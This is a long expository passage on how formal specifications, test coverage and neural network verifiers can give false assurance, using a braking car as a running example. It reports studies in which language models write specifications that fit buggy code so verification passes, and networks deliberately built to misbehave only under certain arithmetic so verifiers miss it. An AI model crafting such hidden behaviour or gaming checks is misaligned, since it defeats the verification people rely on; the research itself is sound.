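*VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this leaves undetected. Language models wrote contracts and proofs for Rust functions, and the verifier accepted 7,081 of them. A vacuity check flagged 104 of these, or about 1.5%. Tests with known inputs and outputs flagged 1,672, and a logical comparison with a reference contract flagged 3,765. Only 42.3% passed all three checks. In one example, the function should return the shortest list in a collection, but the contract specified only the length of the answer, so for a collection containing [1, 2] and [3] it allowed [9].

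Some of the flagged contracts may be correct. The only evidence against more than half of them was a failed proof attempt. The reference contracts also contained errors, and reviewers judged 36 of 61 suspicious ones to be probably defective.

Contradictory assumptions need a separate check. Adding an assertion that must fail, such as "1 = 2", as described in the previous section, would expose the faulty Rust harness above, but this test is less reliable for proofs that involve harder mathematics. Tolmach and Klaus describe a tool that translates informal mathematics into formal statements. When researchers gave it the deliberately wrong step "3ˣ = 5, so 3ˣ⁺² = 51" (the correct answer is 45), the tool declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the false statement became provable. The "1 = 2" test exposes such a contradiction only if the verifier can find it.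 Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026) use this test in *DafnyCert* and point out that it can miss a contradiction.

### Breaking the program on purpose

Engineers can also change the program and check whether the property still holds, a method called mutation testing. If they delete the command that applies the brakes and the verifier still returns "holds", the property does not depend on braking. If they replaced the detector with one that never reports anything, the first version of the braking property would still hold, which would reveal its flaw.

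Mutation testing and vacuity detection are closely related. Both repeat the verification on an altered input, according to a survey by Kupferman quoted in *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean* (2026).

*MutDafny* (Amaral, Mendes and Campos, 2025) made 118,458 small changes to 794 programs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. On average, the specifications caught 82% of the changes. One person spent eight hours examining 284 of the undetected changes. Of these, 77 exposed a total of five weak specifications, 157 had not altered the program's behaviour and 50 remained unclear. One of the weak specifications was for a function that lists the items two arrays have in common. It required every listed item to be in both arrays, but did not require every common item to be listed, so a program that always returned an empty list passed.

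Silva and colleagues call a specification weak only if a second program also satisfies it but gives a different output for the same valid input, so harmless changes to a program don't count. In one exercise, a function works out how many rungs to add to a ladder, but its specification requires only that the answer is not negative. Their tool replaced the whole function with "return 0", and the verifier accepted it. For a ladder whose only rung is at height 463, with a maximum step of 1, the original function returns 462 rather than 0.

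By this definition, 3,323 of the 3,910 specifications examined were weak. They were for benchmark exercises rather than industrial code. A weak specification is not always a mistake. A braking controller can brake slightly harder or more gently and still be safe, so its specification should allow more than one output.

A specification can also match a faulty program too closely. If an engineer derives a property from buggy code, almost any change to the code's behaviour will violate the property, even a fix for the bug, so the property does very well in mutation testing. Mutation testing is also unlikely to reveal a missing requirement that the original program already breaks, such as keeping the pavement clear for wheelchairs.

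### Stating the requirement twice

Another check is to have two people independently write a formal property for the same requirement. Given "the car stops in time", one engineer might require a gap of more than zero and the other a gap of at least 5 m. The disagreement shows that the requirement is ambiguous.

In *When Verification Is Not Agreement*, Maji (2026) tried this with language models on 96 texts that set out who may take part in a clinical trial. One model, GPT-4.1-mini, produced two versions of each text, first with instructions to be literal and then with instructions to consider the clinical intent. The two versions agreed for 54 of the 91 usable texts (59.3%) and contradicted each other for 26.4%. For the other 14.3%, one version omitted limits that the other included. The different instructions probably explain some of the disagreement. A newer pair of models agreed only 34.4%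 of the time.

The two readings have to be independent. In an earlier version of the experiment, both sides started from the same list of extracted facts, and the verifier found agreement on the first attempt for 50 of 52 texts. This agreement was weak evidence that the facts were right, because both sides would share any error in the list. Even independent readers can share a misunderstanding, and neither is likely to supply a requirement missing from the original text.

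### Properties written by language models

Developers increasingly use language models to write the property as well as the code and the proof. In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) tested how well models write such specifications for 581 programming-contest problems. The tests included inputs contestants had designed to break each other's programs. The best model wrote a specification that passed every test for 77.8% of the problems. The two other leading commercial models did so for 57.8% and 51.1%, and the three open models for between 21.5% and 25.5%.

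The model GPT-5.3-Codex could often solve problems that it had specified incorrectly. Of the 187 problems for which it wrote a wrong specification, it wrote a correct ordinary program for 153. Testing only whether its specifications accepted correct behaviour overstated its success. It passed 76.6% of the problems on those tests, but only 57.8% when the specifications also had to reject invalid inputs and wrong outputs. For the braking car, the equivalent check is to write down some crashes, including one with an undetected pedestrian, and confirm that the property rules them out.

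A language model is also an unreliable reviewer. When Agarwal and colleagues asked GPT-5.3-Codex to judge its own specifications, it accepted 49 of 191 that were wrong.

Other studies found similar weaknesses. Four of the five weak specifications that Amaral and colleagues found in 2025 came from programs written by language models. Silva and colleagues found that 252 (70.2%) of 359 specifications from a benchmark in which a language model was meant to write strong ones allowed more than one output for the same input. Tolmach and Klaus cite an AI agent whose formal versions of graduate-level mathematics passed the proof tool's basic checks 89.5% of the time but were faithful to the original only 60.5% of the time. The strongest models at the end of 2026 are newer than the ones in these studies and probably do better.

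Models may also copy a bug from the code into the property. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, gave three models 903 faulty C programs, each with a description of what the program should do, without saying that the code was wrong. A faithful specification would make verification fail. About a quarter of the 2,709 attempts produced a specification that the researchers' tests classed as faithful. In 185 attempts, the faulty program passed verification. In 111 of these, the specification described what the faulty code did, and in the other 74 it was too weak to expose the bug. The researchers had switched off the models' extended reasoning, which may have lowered the results.

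The same study shows why the pass rate is a poor way to choose a method. On correct programs, specifications passed more often when the models received only the code (22.7%) than when they also received the requirement (18.5%). A team that wanted more passes would therefore withhold the requirement, leaving the models with no independent description that could reveal a bug in the code.

Asking the models to work out the expected behaviour from the requirement before using the code raised the number of faithful specifications for the faulty programs only from 676 to 680. Adding rounds of revision based on the verifier's feedback raised the total to 799, but the count for GPT-5.5, the strongest of the three models, fell from 256 to 251. The verifier's output for a failed proof does not show whether the code or the property is wrong, so a model that keeps revising the property may end up fitting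 it to the bug.

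## What do tests leave unchecked?

A test checks a property on one run, and a braking car can meet far more situations than anyone can test. Engineers therefore use coverage measures, which count how many lines of code, neurons, combinations of conditions or miles of road the tests have exercised. Full coverage means something different for each measure, but it never rules out a fault.

### Lines and branches of code

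Line coverage is the share of lines that ran in at least one test. Branch coverage also requires every decision in the code to have gone both ways. Suppose the braking function is

```c
float brake(float gap) {
    if (gap < 25) return 6;
    return 0;
}
```

Two tests, with gaps of 10 m and 30 m, achieve full line and branch coverage. Neither checks what happens if the detector crashes and sends NaN ("not a number"). The comparison `NaN < 25` is false, so the car doesn't brake. Coverage also can't reveal missing code, such as a line that applies the brakes when the camera's data arrives late.

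Aviation engineers use a stricter measure, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires tests in which each condition changes the outcome on its own. Tests that meet this requirement can still miss the fault in `pedestrian || cyclist && gap < 25`, the expression from the previous section that covers pedestrians at any distance instead of only within 25 m.

| Pedestrian | Cyclist | Gap | Result | Wanted |
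|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | 10 m | brake | brake |
| no | no | 10 m | don't brake | don't brake |
| no | yes | 10 m | brake | brake |
| no | yes | 30 m | don't brake | don't brake |

Each row differs from the next in one condition, and the outcome changes every time, so these four tests satisfy MC/DC. All four give the intended result, and only a test with a pedestrian at 30 m would expose the mistake.

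Line coverage is close to meaningless for a neural network, because the code runs the same loops of multiplication and addition for every image, and what the network has learned is in its weights. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) found in *DeepXplore* that, for most of the systems they tested, a single random input ran 100% of the code while activating less than 10% of the neurons. Branch coverage is little better. The code for a ReLU makes one decision, whether its input is positive, and a single image usually covers both outcomes because some of the network's thousands of units receive positive inputs and others don't.

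### Neurons activated

Pei and colleagues proposed neuron coverage instead. For a set of tests T and a threshold t, it is

neuron coverage = (number of neurons whose output exceeds t for at least one test in T) / (number of neurons).

Tests can reach 100% neuron coverage and still miss a false property, as the two-ReLU network from earlier, y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), shows. With the activation threshold t = 0, the input 0.5 activates one neuron and −0.5 activates the other, so two tests reach 100%. Both give y = 0.5, which satisfies the false property "y is at most 0.9". Raising the threshold to 0.75 does not help, because 0.8 and −0.8 then reach 100% and also satisfy the property.

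Researchers soon devised finer versions. One divides each neuron's output range into sections and requires a test in every section. With ten sections, this would expose the false property above, because some test would have to push a neuron's output above 0.9. In larger networks, however, a fault may depend on many neurons at once, and covering each one separately does not cover their combinations. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) describes six measures, including a version of MC/DC, and applies them to several networks, including TaxiNet, the taxiing network discussed earlier.

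DeepXplore found thousands of faults. In one, a steering network correctly turned left for one image but turned right, into a guardrail, for a slightly darker copy. But the program searched simultaneously for high neuron coverage and for inputs on which similar networks disagreed, so its success does not show that the coverage helped. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argued that the faults credited to high coverage more likely came from the search for misleading inputs. Another paper stated its finding in its title, *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019).

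Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) ran the largest of these early tests in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* They took two standard algorithms that alter images to fool a network and added a term that rewards activating more neurons. The modified algorithms produced 2,095 test suites with over 200,000 images, for eight networks that recognise digits, classify small photos or steer a car. The researchers computed 64 correlations for each of three qualities.

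| Quality of the test suite | Strong positive link with neuron coverage | Negative link |
|---|---|---|
| finds defects | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
| has realistic images | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| produces a balanced range of outputs | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

A team that tried to increase neuron coverage would thus often have generated stranger images and found fewer defects. Harel-Canada and colleagues count only successful attacks as defects, so their study does not directly measure how well coverage finds other faults, such as a missed pedestrian in an unaltered photo. They object to using neuron coverage as the goal when generating tests, but they do not call it useless.

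### Later measures

No single measure has replaced neuron coverage. The leading candidate was Neural Coverage (NLC), which Yuan and colleagues introduced in 2023. It measures how widely neuron outputs vary, and how they vary together, without using a threshold. In *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”* (2026), Kim, Humbatova and colleagues argue that NLC isn't really a coverage measure.

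For a single neuron, NLC is the variance of its outputs. Two tests with outputs of 10 and −10 score 100. Adding tests with outputs of 5 and −5 lowers the score to (100 + 100 + 25 + 25)/4 = 62.5, although the larger suite checks everything the smaller one did. Yuan and colleagues avoid this by ignoring tests that lower the score, but then the score depends on the order of the tests. It ends at 62.5 if the tests with 5 and −5 run first and at 100 if they run last. On real networks, shuffling the same images changed the score by up to 10.42%. NLC also has no maximum, so a team can't use it to decide when to stop testing.

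Kim and colleagues recommend judging a coverage measure by whether it tracks the discovery of real faults, or of faults planted through mutation testing. They created 101 mutated versions of an image classifier, and the standard test images exposed 44 of them. Slightly altered versions of those images, which did not change the original network's answers, exposed 46. Some of the planted faults may be harmless, but a test set that misses more than half of them is not thorough.

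Kim and colleagues describe Input Domain Coverage, which measures coverage of the inputs rather than the neurons. It trains a second network to summarise each image as a few features, then counts which combinations of features the tests include. They report that it correlates strongly with fault detection, but it still depends on the images used to train the second network. There is also no comprehensive collection of real neural network faults yet on which to compare all these measures.

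### Ten conditions with ten values each

Engineers can also list the conditions, such as the weather, the light, the road surface, the car's speed and the pedestrian's clothing. Ten conditions with ten values each give 10 billion (10¹⁰) combinations. At one minute per simulated trip, a single computer would need about 19,000 years to run them all.

A common compromise is to cover every pair of values, so that some test combines rain with dusk, another combines rain with dark clothing, and so on. Any two conditions have 10 × 10 = 100 pairs of values, and one test covers only one of those pairs, so the suite needs at least 100 tests. It does not need many more. Number the conditions from 0 to 9, let a and b each run from 0 to 10, and give condition i the value

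(a + i × b) mod 11,

the remainder after dividing by 11. Because 11 is prime, any two conditions take every pair of values exactly once in these 121 tests. Each condition has only ten values, numbered 0 to 9, so the engineer replaces every 10 with any of them.

Cutting 10 billion tests to 121 relies on failures needing no more than two conditions. Any three conditions have 1,000 combinations, so 121 tests leave at least 879 of them untried. Pei and colleagues describe a crash in which a Tesla on Autopilot failed to recognise a trailer because it was white, stood high off the road and was in front of a bright sky. A pairwise suite would include white trailers against bright skies and white trailers that stand high, but might never combine all three conditions.

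Like a model, a pairwise suite also covers only the conditions and values that somebody thought to list.

Testing can do better for some conventional code. Eder, Huang and Peleska (2021), in *Complete Agent-driven Model-based System Testing for Autonomous Systems*, describe test suites that, under stated hypotheses, every correct program passes and every faulty one fails. They call such suites complete, which is a stronger claim than completeness in a verifier. In their example, a train controller's inputs, such as position and speed, can take infinitely many values, but its only outputs are accelerate, coast and brake. Engineers can therefore group inputs that the controller should treat alike and test a representative of each group. Engineers with access to the source code can also check the hypotheses, which limit, for example, the number of internal states in the program. Nobody knows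 how to sort camera images into such groups for a trained detector.

### What a run of passes shows

If engineers can't cover every situation, they can sample situations at random and estimate how often the system fails. Suppose each run fails independently with probability p. The chance that n runs all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

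After 3,000 test runs without a failure, the upper bound on the system's failure rate is one in 1,000, with 95% confidence. A system that failed more often would have had less than a 5% chance of passing every run.

The bound holds only for the mix of conditions in the sample. If 1% of the 3,000 trips were on ice, the bound for ice alone comes from only 30 trips and is about one failure in ten. If none were on ice, there is no bound for ice. Repeated runs of one scenario do not count as separate samples of the road.

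### Distance driven

Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to driverless cars in a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND. Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, and 32,719 people died on the roads in 2013, or about 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a fleet does no worse, it would have to cover

3 / (1.09 per 100 million miles) ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death, a figure that *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* also reports. One hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need about 12.5 years. As Ladkin (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, points out, aviation researchers had published such calculations almost a quarter of a century before.

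Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has now covered the distance that in 2016 seemed too long for anyone to support a safety claim by test driving. It had passed 300 million miles by late October 2026, according to *Waymo supera 300 milhões de milhas autônomas, mas prejuízo dispara* (Fraga, 2026). *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026) reports that Tesla's robotaxis had passed 1 million miles without a safety monitor in the car by early September. In December Tesla announced 10 million autonomous miles, but *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* (Kothari) notes that this may include supervised driving.

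The table gives the bound that each distance would support if nobody had died.

| Distance | Upper bound, deaths per 100 million miles | Compared with human drivers in 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million miles | 300 | 275 times |
| 10 million miles | 30 | 27 times |
| 275 million miles | 1.09 | equal |
| 300 million miles | 1.0 | 8% lower |

A single death raises the numerator from 3 to about 4.7, so the fleet needs about 435 million miles to support the same claim. The human figure includes deaths in crashes that another driver caused, so a fair comparison has to count those for the fleet as well.

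Injuries are a better basis for comparison because they are more common. At the human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, a fleet would see about 231 in 300 million miles, which is enough to detect a large difference. Waymo itself reports that its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers (Carscoops, *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes*, 2026). A reduction that large over such a distance would be hard to attribute to chance, though it could partly reflect where and when the cars drive.

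The total also doesn't show differences between kinds of road. Digital Journal's *Waymo pulls self-driving cars from US freeways after California ban* (2026) reports that Waymo temporarily restricted its freeway service in November 2026 after a ban in California. If, say, 5% of the 300 million miles had been on freeways, the bound for freeways would be 20 deaths per 100 million miles, even with no deaths.

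### Deciding whether a run passed

Testers who count clean runs need a way to recognise a failure. If a simulated car fails to detect a pedestrian who happens to walk out of its path in time, a harness that checks only for collisions records a pass. For tests on photos, someone has to label each image. DeepXplore avoids labelling by comparing several networks and investigating where they disagree, but if all of them miss the same pedestrian, they agree and the test passes.

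Many robot tests check only that the software did not crash, which is an even weaker criterion. Zizyte, Hutchison and colleagues (2021), in *The Importance of Safety Invariants in Robustness Testing Autonomy Systems*, measured what such tests miss. They replayed recorded messages inside nine robot systems, including a ground vehicle, a drone and a warehouse robot, and replaced some values with unexpected ones. During each run, they checked safety conditions such as speed limits, joint angles and the time between messages. The study concerns robot software in general, not trained components specifically.

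On the ground vehicle, 22 of the 27 bugs would have gone unnoticed without these checks. Across all nine systems, the total in the study's table is 38 of 75, although the text has different figures for two of the smaller systems. The ground vehicle was the only system whose developers supplied a concrete safety specification. For the others, the researchers worked out conditions from manuals and normal behaviour, and the share was lower, at 16 of 48. The systems differ in other ways too, but the testers probably missed violations of requirements nobody had told them about.

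Even simple conditions are easy to check incorrectly. Several systems failed to enforce their speed limits when the speed was negative or NaN. A check written as `speed > limit` catches neither, since −20 is not greater than 15 and any such comparison with NaN is false. The drone software ArduPilot exceeded its limit even in normal operation, because each component of its velocity was within the limit but the combined speed was not. For example, a drone moving at 12 m/s forwards and 12 m/s sideways has a combined speed of about 17 m/s.

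A failed check is useful only if someone acts on it. Researchers found that the arm of a robot designed to assist people could hit the robot's own body, and they told the developers. The developers did not fix the problem, and the arm later hit the body during use, destroying the tool at the end of the arm.

### After an update

Test results apply to the version of the software that was tested. Koopman, who also worked on the robot study, warns in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025) that every software update and every change in the surroundings potentially invalidates earlier driving experience.

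Counting only the miles driven since the last software update would leave Waymo with very few. The company adds about 50 million miles a quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026), or 3.8 million a week. If it updated its software weekly, the bound would be about 78 deaths per 100 million miles, some 70 times the human rate. To reach 275 million miles on one version, it would have to go more than 16 months without changing the software, even to fix safety problems.

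Discarding all miles driven before an update is too strict for a small change, such as a corrected street name, but counting all of them assumes that no update made anything worse. For conventional code, engineers can see which lines changed and repeat the tests that use them. Retraining a network can alter every learned number while leaving the code identical, so engineers can't choose tests this way. Average performance can also improve while some cases get worse. If the old detector misses 100 of 10,000 pedestrians and the new one misses 80, the old one may have detected 30 of those 80.

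New hardware raises the same problem. *What California regulators want from Waymo* (Nusca, 2026) shows the Ojai, an electric car with the sixth generation of Waymo's driving system. Miles driven by earlier generations are only indirect evidence about the sixth, because different sensors give the software different inputs.

Rerunning the old tests after each update catches faults that return, but it does not make the 3/n bound valid again. Suppose a detector fails on 1% of images and a random sample of 1,000 contains ten failures. The engineers retrain it on those ten images until all 1,000 pass. The formula now gives a bound of 0.3%, but if the retraining fixed only those ten images, the detector still fails on about 1% of new ones. To estimate the new version's failure rate, the engineers need images that they did not use in any part of the repair.

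## Can the verifier be wrong, and is the verified network the one that runs?

Tests leave most situations unchecked, which is the main reason to use a verifier. But a verifier is a program too, and it works on a description of the network, not on the network in the car. Suppose a verifier returns "holds" for the property that the car's detector never overestimates a distance by more than 3.25 m. Even if the property and the range of images are right, the result can be wrong for three reasons:

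- The verifier contains a bug, such as a wrong formula for one type of layer.
- The verifier's method is right, but rounding in its own calculations moves a bound to the wrong side of the limit.
- The verifier is right about the network as a mathematical function, but the deployed network rounds its calculations on the car's computer and gives different outputs.

Better programming can remove a verifier's bugs and careful arithmetic can control its rounding, but neither makes the result apply to the deployed network if the verifier analysed a different function from the one that network computes.

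### Planting counterexamples to catch a verifier

A wrong "holds" is hard to notice unless somebody knows a counterexample. Developers usually compare several tools, but this fails when only one of them can solve a problem. At the 2023 VNN-COMP competition, the verifier Marabou returned "holds" on every problem in a set of vision transformers, a type of image network. No other entrant could find a violation, and the error was discovered only later.

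Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, therefore built problems with known counterexamples. They trained 26 small networks of nine designs to classify random inputs of 10, 25 or 75 numbers into two classes. Each property was local robustness with the correct label, and ε was 0.2 or 0.5. For ten inputs per network, the researchers picked a random point near the edge of the region the property covers and trained the network to mislabel it, for a total of 260 planted counterexamples. They added ten problems per network without a planted counterexample, so that developers could not simply answer "violated" every time.

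The planted points also had to be hard to find. Verifiers often begin with a quick attack that searches for a violation by changing the input step by step to make the network's answer worse. If the attack found the planted point, the tool would correctly return "violated" and never run its proof code. The researchers therefore trained the network to mislabel the planted point by only a narrow margin, because a confident mistake is easier for an attack to find. In each round of training, they also attacked the network and taught it the right labels for the inputs that the attack produced. Correcting the network on these inputs tended to spoil its answers on earlier ones, so they kept training on the attacks from the last 300 rounds.

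The mislabelled pockets that remained were tiny. In one network with 25 inputs and an ε of 0.5, the planted points lay on average 0.00026 from the nearest correctly labelled input. A cube that extends this far in each direction fills about one part in 10⁸² of the region, so random tests would almost certainly miss it. The researchers then attacked the finished networks much harder, using 1,000 starting points with 5,000 steps from each, and ran a second set of attacks. They discarded the 54 problems that failed this screening and kept the other 206.

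They ran four verifiers on these problems. They tried two of the verifiers with two ways of splitting a problem into cases, and one in two versions. The table shows every network on which a tool wrongly returned "holds".

| Network | Hidden counterexamples | α,β-CROWN, splitting on ReLUs / inputs | NeuralSAT, splitting on ReLUs / inputs | Marabou 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average pooling, 75 inputs | 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 0 |
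| Average pooling, 25 inputs | 9 | 9 / 6 | 9 / 3 | 0 |
| Tanh, 75 inputs | 10 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 10 |
| Vision transformer, 25 inputs | 10 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 9 |
| Vision transformer, 75 inputs | 10 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 10 |

PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou gave no wrong "holds" answers, though neither supports the vision transformers.

An average pooling layer takes the mean of the values in a small window, moves the window by a fixed step and repeats. The pooling errors occurred because the code that computed the bounds assumed that the step always equals the window's width. In these networks it did not, so the code silently computed bounds for a different layer. Both α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT use this code, which is part of the auto_LiRPA library, so an engineer who compared the two tools would have seen them agree on the same wrong answers. The library's developers have since fixed the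 bug. The cause of Marabou's errors is still unknown, but its developers suspect a problem in how the tool interacts with an external solver.

A clean result on SoundnessBench is much weaker evidence than a failure. The networks are small, and the benchmark would miss a bug in any type of layer they don't contain. A tool can also avoid mistakes by returning "unknown". On the simplest convolutional networks, PyRAT proved 25% of the problems without planted counterexamples, while the best tool proved 47.5%.

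### Wrong answers in the competition

VNN-COMP's organisers do not know the right answer to most of the competition's problems, so they settle disagreements by running each reported counterexample through the network. If the output violates the property, every tool that returned "holds" is wrong and loses points. If no tool finds a valid counterexample, a wrong "holds" earns as many points as a correct one.

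For the 2025 competition, Kaulen and colleagues recorded 62 incorrect results or missing counterexamples when they required an exact violation, and 495 when they allowed a tolerance of one millionth. SobolBox, which is openly unsound when it returns "holds", accounted for 55 of the 62 and 437 of the 495. The organisers considered a tolerance because they had found counterexamples that violated a property on one computer but not on another.

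The choice of rule decided whether some wrong answers were counted as wrong. The 2025 competition included 50 problems from SoundnessBench, all designed to have counterexamples. Under the exact rule, NeuralSAT received points for 12 "holds" answers on these problems, and a tool called CORA received points for 18. Under the tolerant rule, the organisers counted all 30 as wrong.

But a tolerance can also change whether a property holds. The two-ReLU network from earlier outputs y = |x|, so y is at most 1 for every x in [−1, 1]. If the organisers accept inputs up to a millionth outside this range, x = 1.000001 becomes a counterexample. Two tools could then both follow the rules, with one proving the property and the other refuting it.

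Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a compromise for judging counterexamples. The input must now meet the stated limits exactly, and the organisers compute the output with fixed software versions on an ordinary processor. If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample can prove other tools wrong. If the output falls short of a violation by no more than 10⁻⁴, the tool that found the counterexample still gets its points, but no other tool loses any. The organisers acknowledge that borderline verdicts can still depend on how the computer evaluates the network.

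The 2026 report lists 1,135 incorrect results or missing counterexamples. Of these, 955 came from Agate, a new tool whose developer had introduced a last-minute bug in the code that prepares counterexamples for output. A tool with this bug can find a real violation but report the wrong input for it, which would not lead to a false pass. The other 180 came from seven tools, including 94 from NeuralSAT, 58 from nnenum and one from the winner, α,β-CROWN. The total combines wrong "holds" answers with faulty counterexamples, so it does not show how many false passes the tools would have caused or whether the tools became less reliable after 2025.

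Vibecheck, which its two developers built over two months with Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, came second. It solved 3,108 problems in the main part of the competition, against the winner's 3,164, and the organisers recorded no wrong answers from it. Several older tools have worse records, but the count would not include a wrong "holds" on a problem that no other tool could refute.

Errors can also arise before the analysis starts. In earlier years, each team wrote its own code to read the property files, and the tools differed subtly in what they accepted. The 2026 competition introduced a format with a formal grammar and ready-made readers for several programming languages. The shared format should reduce disagreements, but a bug in a shared reader would affect every tool that uses it, as the pooling bug did.

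Developers can catch some verifier bugs by running the network on sample inputs and comparing the outputs with the computed bounds, as ACT, another 2026 entrant, does. If an output clearly falls outside its bounds, the bounds are wrong. This check needs neither a known answer nor a second verifier, but it finds only errors large enough for a sample to expose.

### How rounding changes a sum

Computers usually store the numbers in a neural network in a floating-point format, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. Single precision keeps 24 binary digits and double precision keeps 53. Consider the sum

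2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴.

The exact value of (1 + 2²⁴) − 2²⁴ is 1. In single precision, the computer adds 1 to 2²⁴ (16,777,216). The result, 16,777,217, needs 25 binary digits, so the computer rounds it to 16,777,216. Subtracting 2²⁴ then leaves 0. Double precision has room for the extra digit, so it gives 1.

The order of operations also matters. If a single-precision program computes 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ first and then adds 1, it gets 1. Double precision has the same weakness at 2⁵³.

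The order of addition can change the result for everyday numbers too, though usually by tiny amounts. In double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A car that brakes when three risk scores add up to more than 0.6 would brake for these scores only if it added them the first way.

Each neuron adds up many products, often hundreds or thousands. There are more than 34 million ways to add ten numbers two at a time, and the programmer rarely chooses among them. The order can depend on the processor, the software library and the number of images the computer handles at once. When many processing units work in parallel, the order can change between two runs of the same program.

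### Rounding inside the verifier

A verifier that doesn't account for its own rounding errors can "prove" a false claim. Many tools pass part of the problem to a general optimisation program, which typically treats a constraint as satisfied if it is violated by no more than about 10⁻⁶. This tolerance is harmless in most engineering problems, but if a later layer of the network multiplies the value by a million, an error of 10⁻⁶ becomes an error of 1.

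Szász and colleagues tested for this weakness with a network that Zombori and others built in 2021 to provoke numerical errors in verifiers. Of the eight verifier set-ups that returned a usable result, three failed to detect the network's bad behaviour, and all three rely on optimisation.

Verifiers usually deal with rounding error by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. The exact value then always lies between the bounds, though they are slightly wider. PyRAT's developers claim that the tool is sound under floating-point arithmetic, but in 2026 they limited the claim to ordinary processors, which excludes the faster graphics processors (GPUs) it can also use.

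### Bounds on the exact network can miss the deployed one

Rounding outwards keeps a verifier's bounds valid for the exact network, but Szász and colleagues prove that this does not guarantee valid bounds for the deployed one. They call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds contain the exact output, and practically sound if its bounds contain every output the deployed network can produce.

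Suppose a verifier evaluates the sum above by computing 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ first and then adding 1. Every step is exact, so the bounds are [1, 1] and the verifier can prove that the result is at least 1. If the deployed program adds the terms in their original order in single precision, it outputs 0. The verifier's bounds are correct for the exact sum, and running it with more digits would not change them.

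The bounds contain the deployed result if the verifier uses the same order of operations and precision as the deployed program. For example, adding 1 to 2²⁴ and rounding outwards gives [2²⁴, 2²⁴ + 2], and then subtracting 2²⁴ gives [0, 2]. The developer therefore has to know the order of operations and make sure it never changes. If it can change, the verifier has to find the orders that give the lowest and highest results, which Szász and colleagues suspect is computationally intractable in general.

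Researchers had noticed parts of this problem before. In 2020, Jia and Rinard showed that floating-point errors could cause a network to misclassify inputs in regions where a verifier had ruled out misclassification. According to Szász and colleagues, their method works only if the verifier and the deployed network use different precision. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, call the difference between the verified and the running network the "implementation gap".

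To see how large the gap can become, Szász and colleagues altered a network that recognises handwritten digits. They made five versions, each designed to behave normally under some kinds of arithmetic and misclassify nearly everything under others. The behaviour of two versions depended on numerical precision, and that of the other three on the order of addition. With the same learned parameters and test images, one of the precision versions recognised 98.11% of the images in double precision and 0.11% in single precision. One of the order versions scored 0.11% when a GPU processed one image at a time and 98.11% when the same GPU processed ten at once.

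The researchers then ran eight verifiers in ten set-ups. All ten set-ups missed the bad behaviour in the precision version they were given and in the hardest of the three order versions. All ten detected it in the easiest order version, and four detected it in the middle one. The researchers attribute those four detections to luck.

The failure on the hardest version is open to some dispute, because its bad behaviour did not appear in any of the eight environments in which the researchers ran it. They argue that a verifier should cover it anyway, since nobody can list every order of operations that a complex computer might use. More importantly, these networks were sabotaged. They show that a "holds" result can be worthless against a supplier who knows the customer's hardware and wants to hide something, but they do not measure how often rounding affects an honestly trained network. There,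 the differences are normally tiny and matter mainly for inputs close to a decision boundary, but Szász and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Shanmugavelu and others created misclassified inputs merely by changing the order of operations.

For the braking car, engineers should therefore treat a property that holds with a wide margin differently from one that barely holds. If the detector's proven worst error is 2 m and the limit is 3.25 m, ordinary rounding is very unlikely to matter, but if the proven worst error is 3.2499999 m, the result may not apply to the car.

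### When the value is not a number

Floating-point arithmetic can also produce values that are not real numbers. Dividing zero by zero gives NaN ("not a number"), and most calculations that involve NaN give NaN again. A verifier that treats the network as a function of real numbers does not cover this case.

Suppose the code around a driving network divides each image by its contrast before passing it on. If the camera fails and sends a uniformly black image, the contrast is zero and the network receives NaN. The network's output, a requested acceleration, then also becomes NaN. Before sending the request to the motor and brakes, the code limits it to between −6 m/s² (full braking) and 3 m/s² (full acceleration). A programmer could write this limit in C in two ways:

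```c
a = fminf(3, fmaxf(a, -6));    // NaN becomes -6: full braking
a = fmaxf(-6, fminf(a, 3));    // NaN becomes 3: full acceleration
```

Both lines give the same result for every ordinary number. But if one input to `fminf` or `fmaxf` is NaN, the function returns the other. With the second line, the car accelerates as hard as it can while the camera sends black images. A proof that the network never requests more than 1 m/s² would not prevent this, because the proof covers only numeric inputs.

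Neural network libraries can also differ in how they handle NaN. Some pass it on, but code that implements a ReLU as "if x is greater than 0, return x, otherwise return 0" turns NaN into 0, because the comparison is false when x is NaN. The network then outputs an ordinary-looking number that has nothing to do with the scene.

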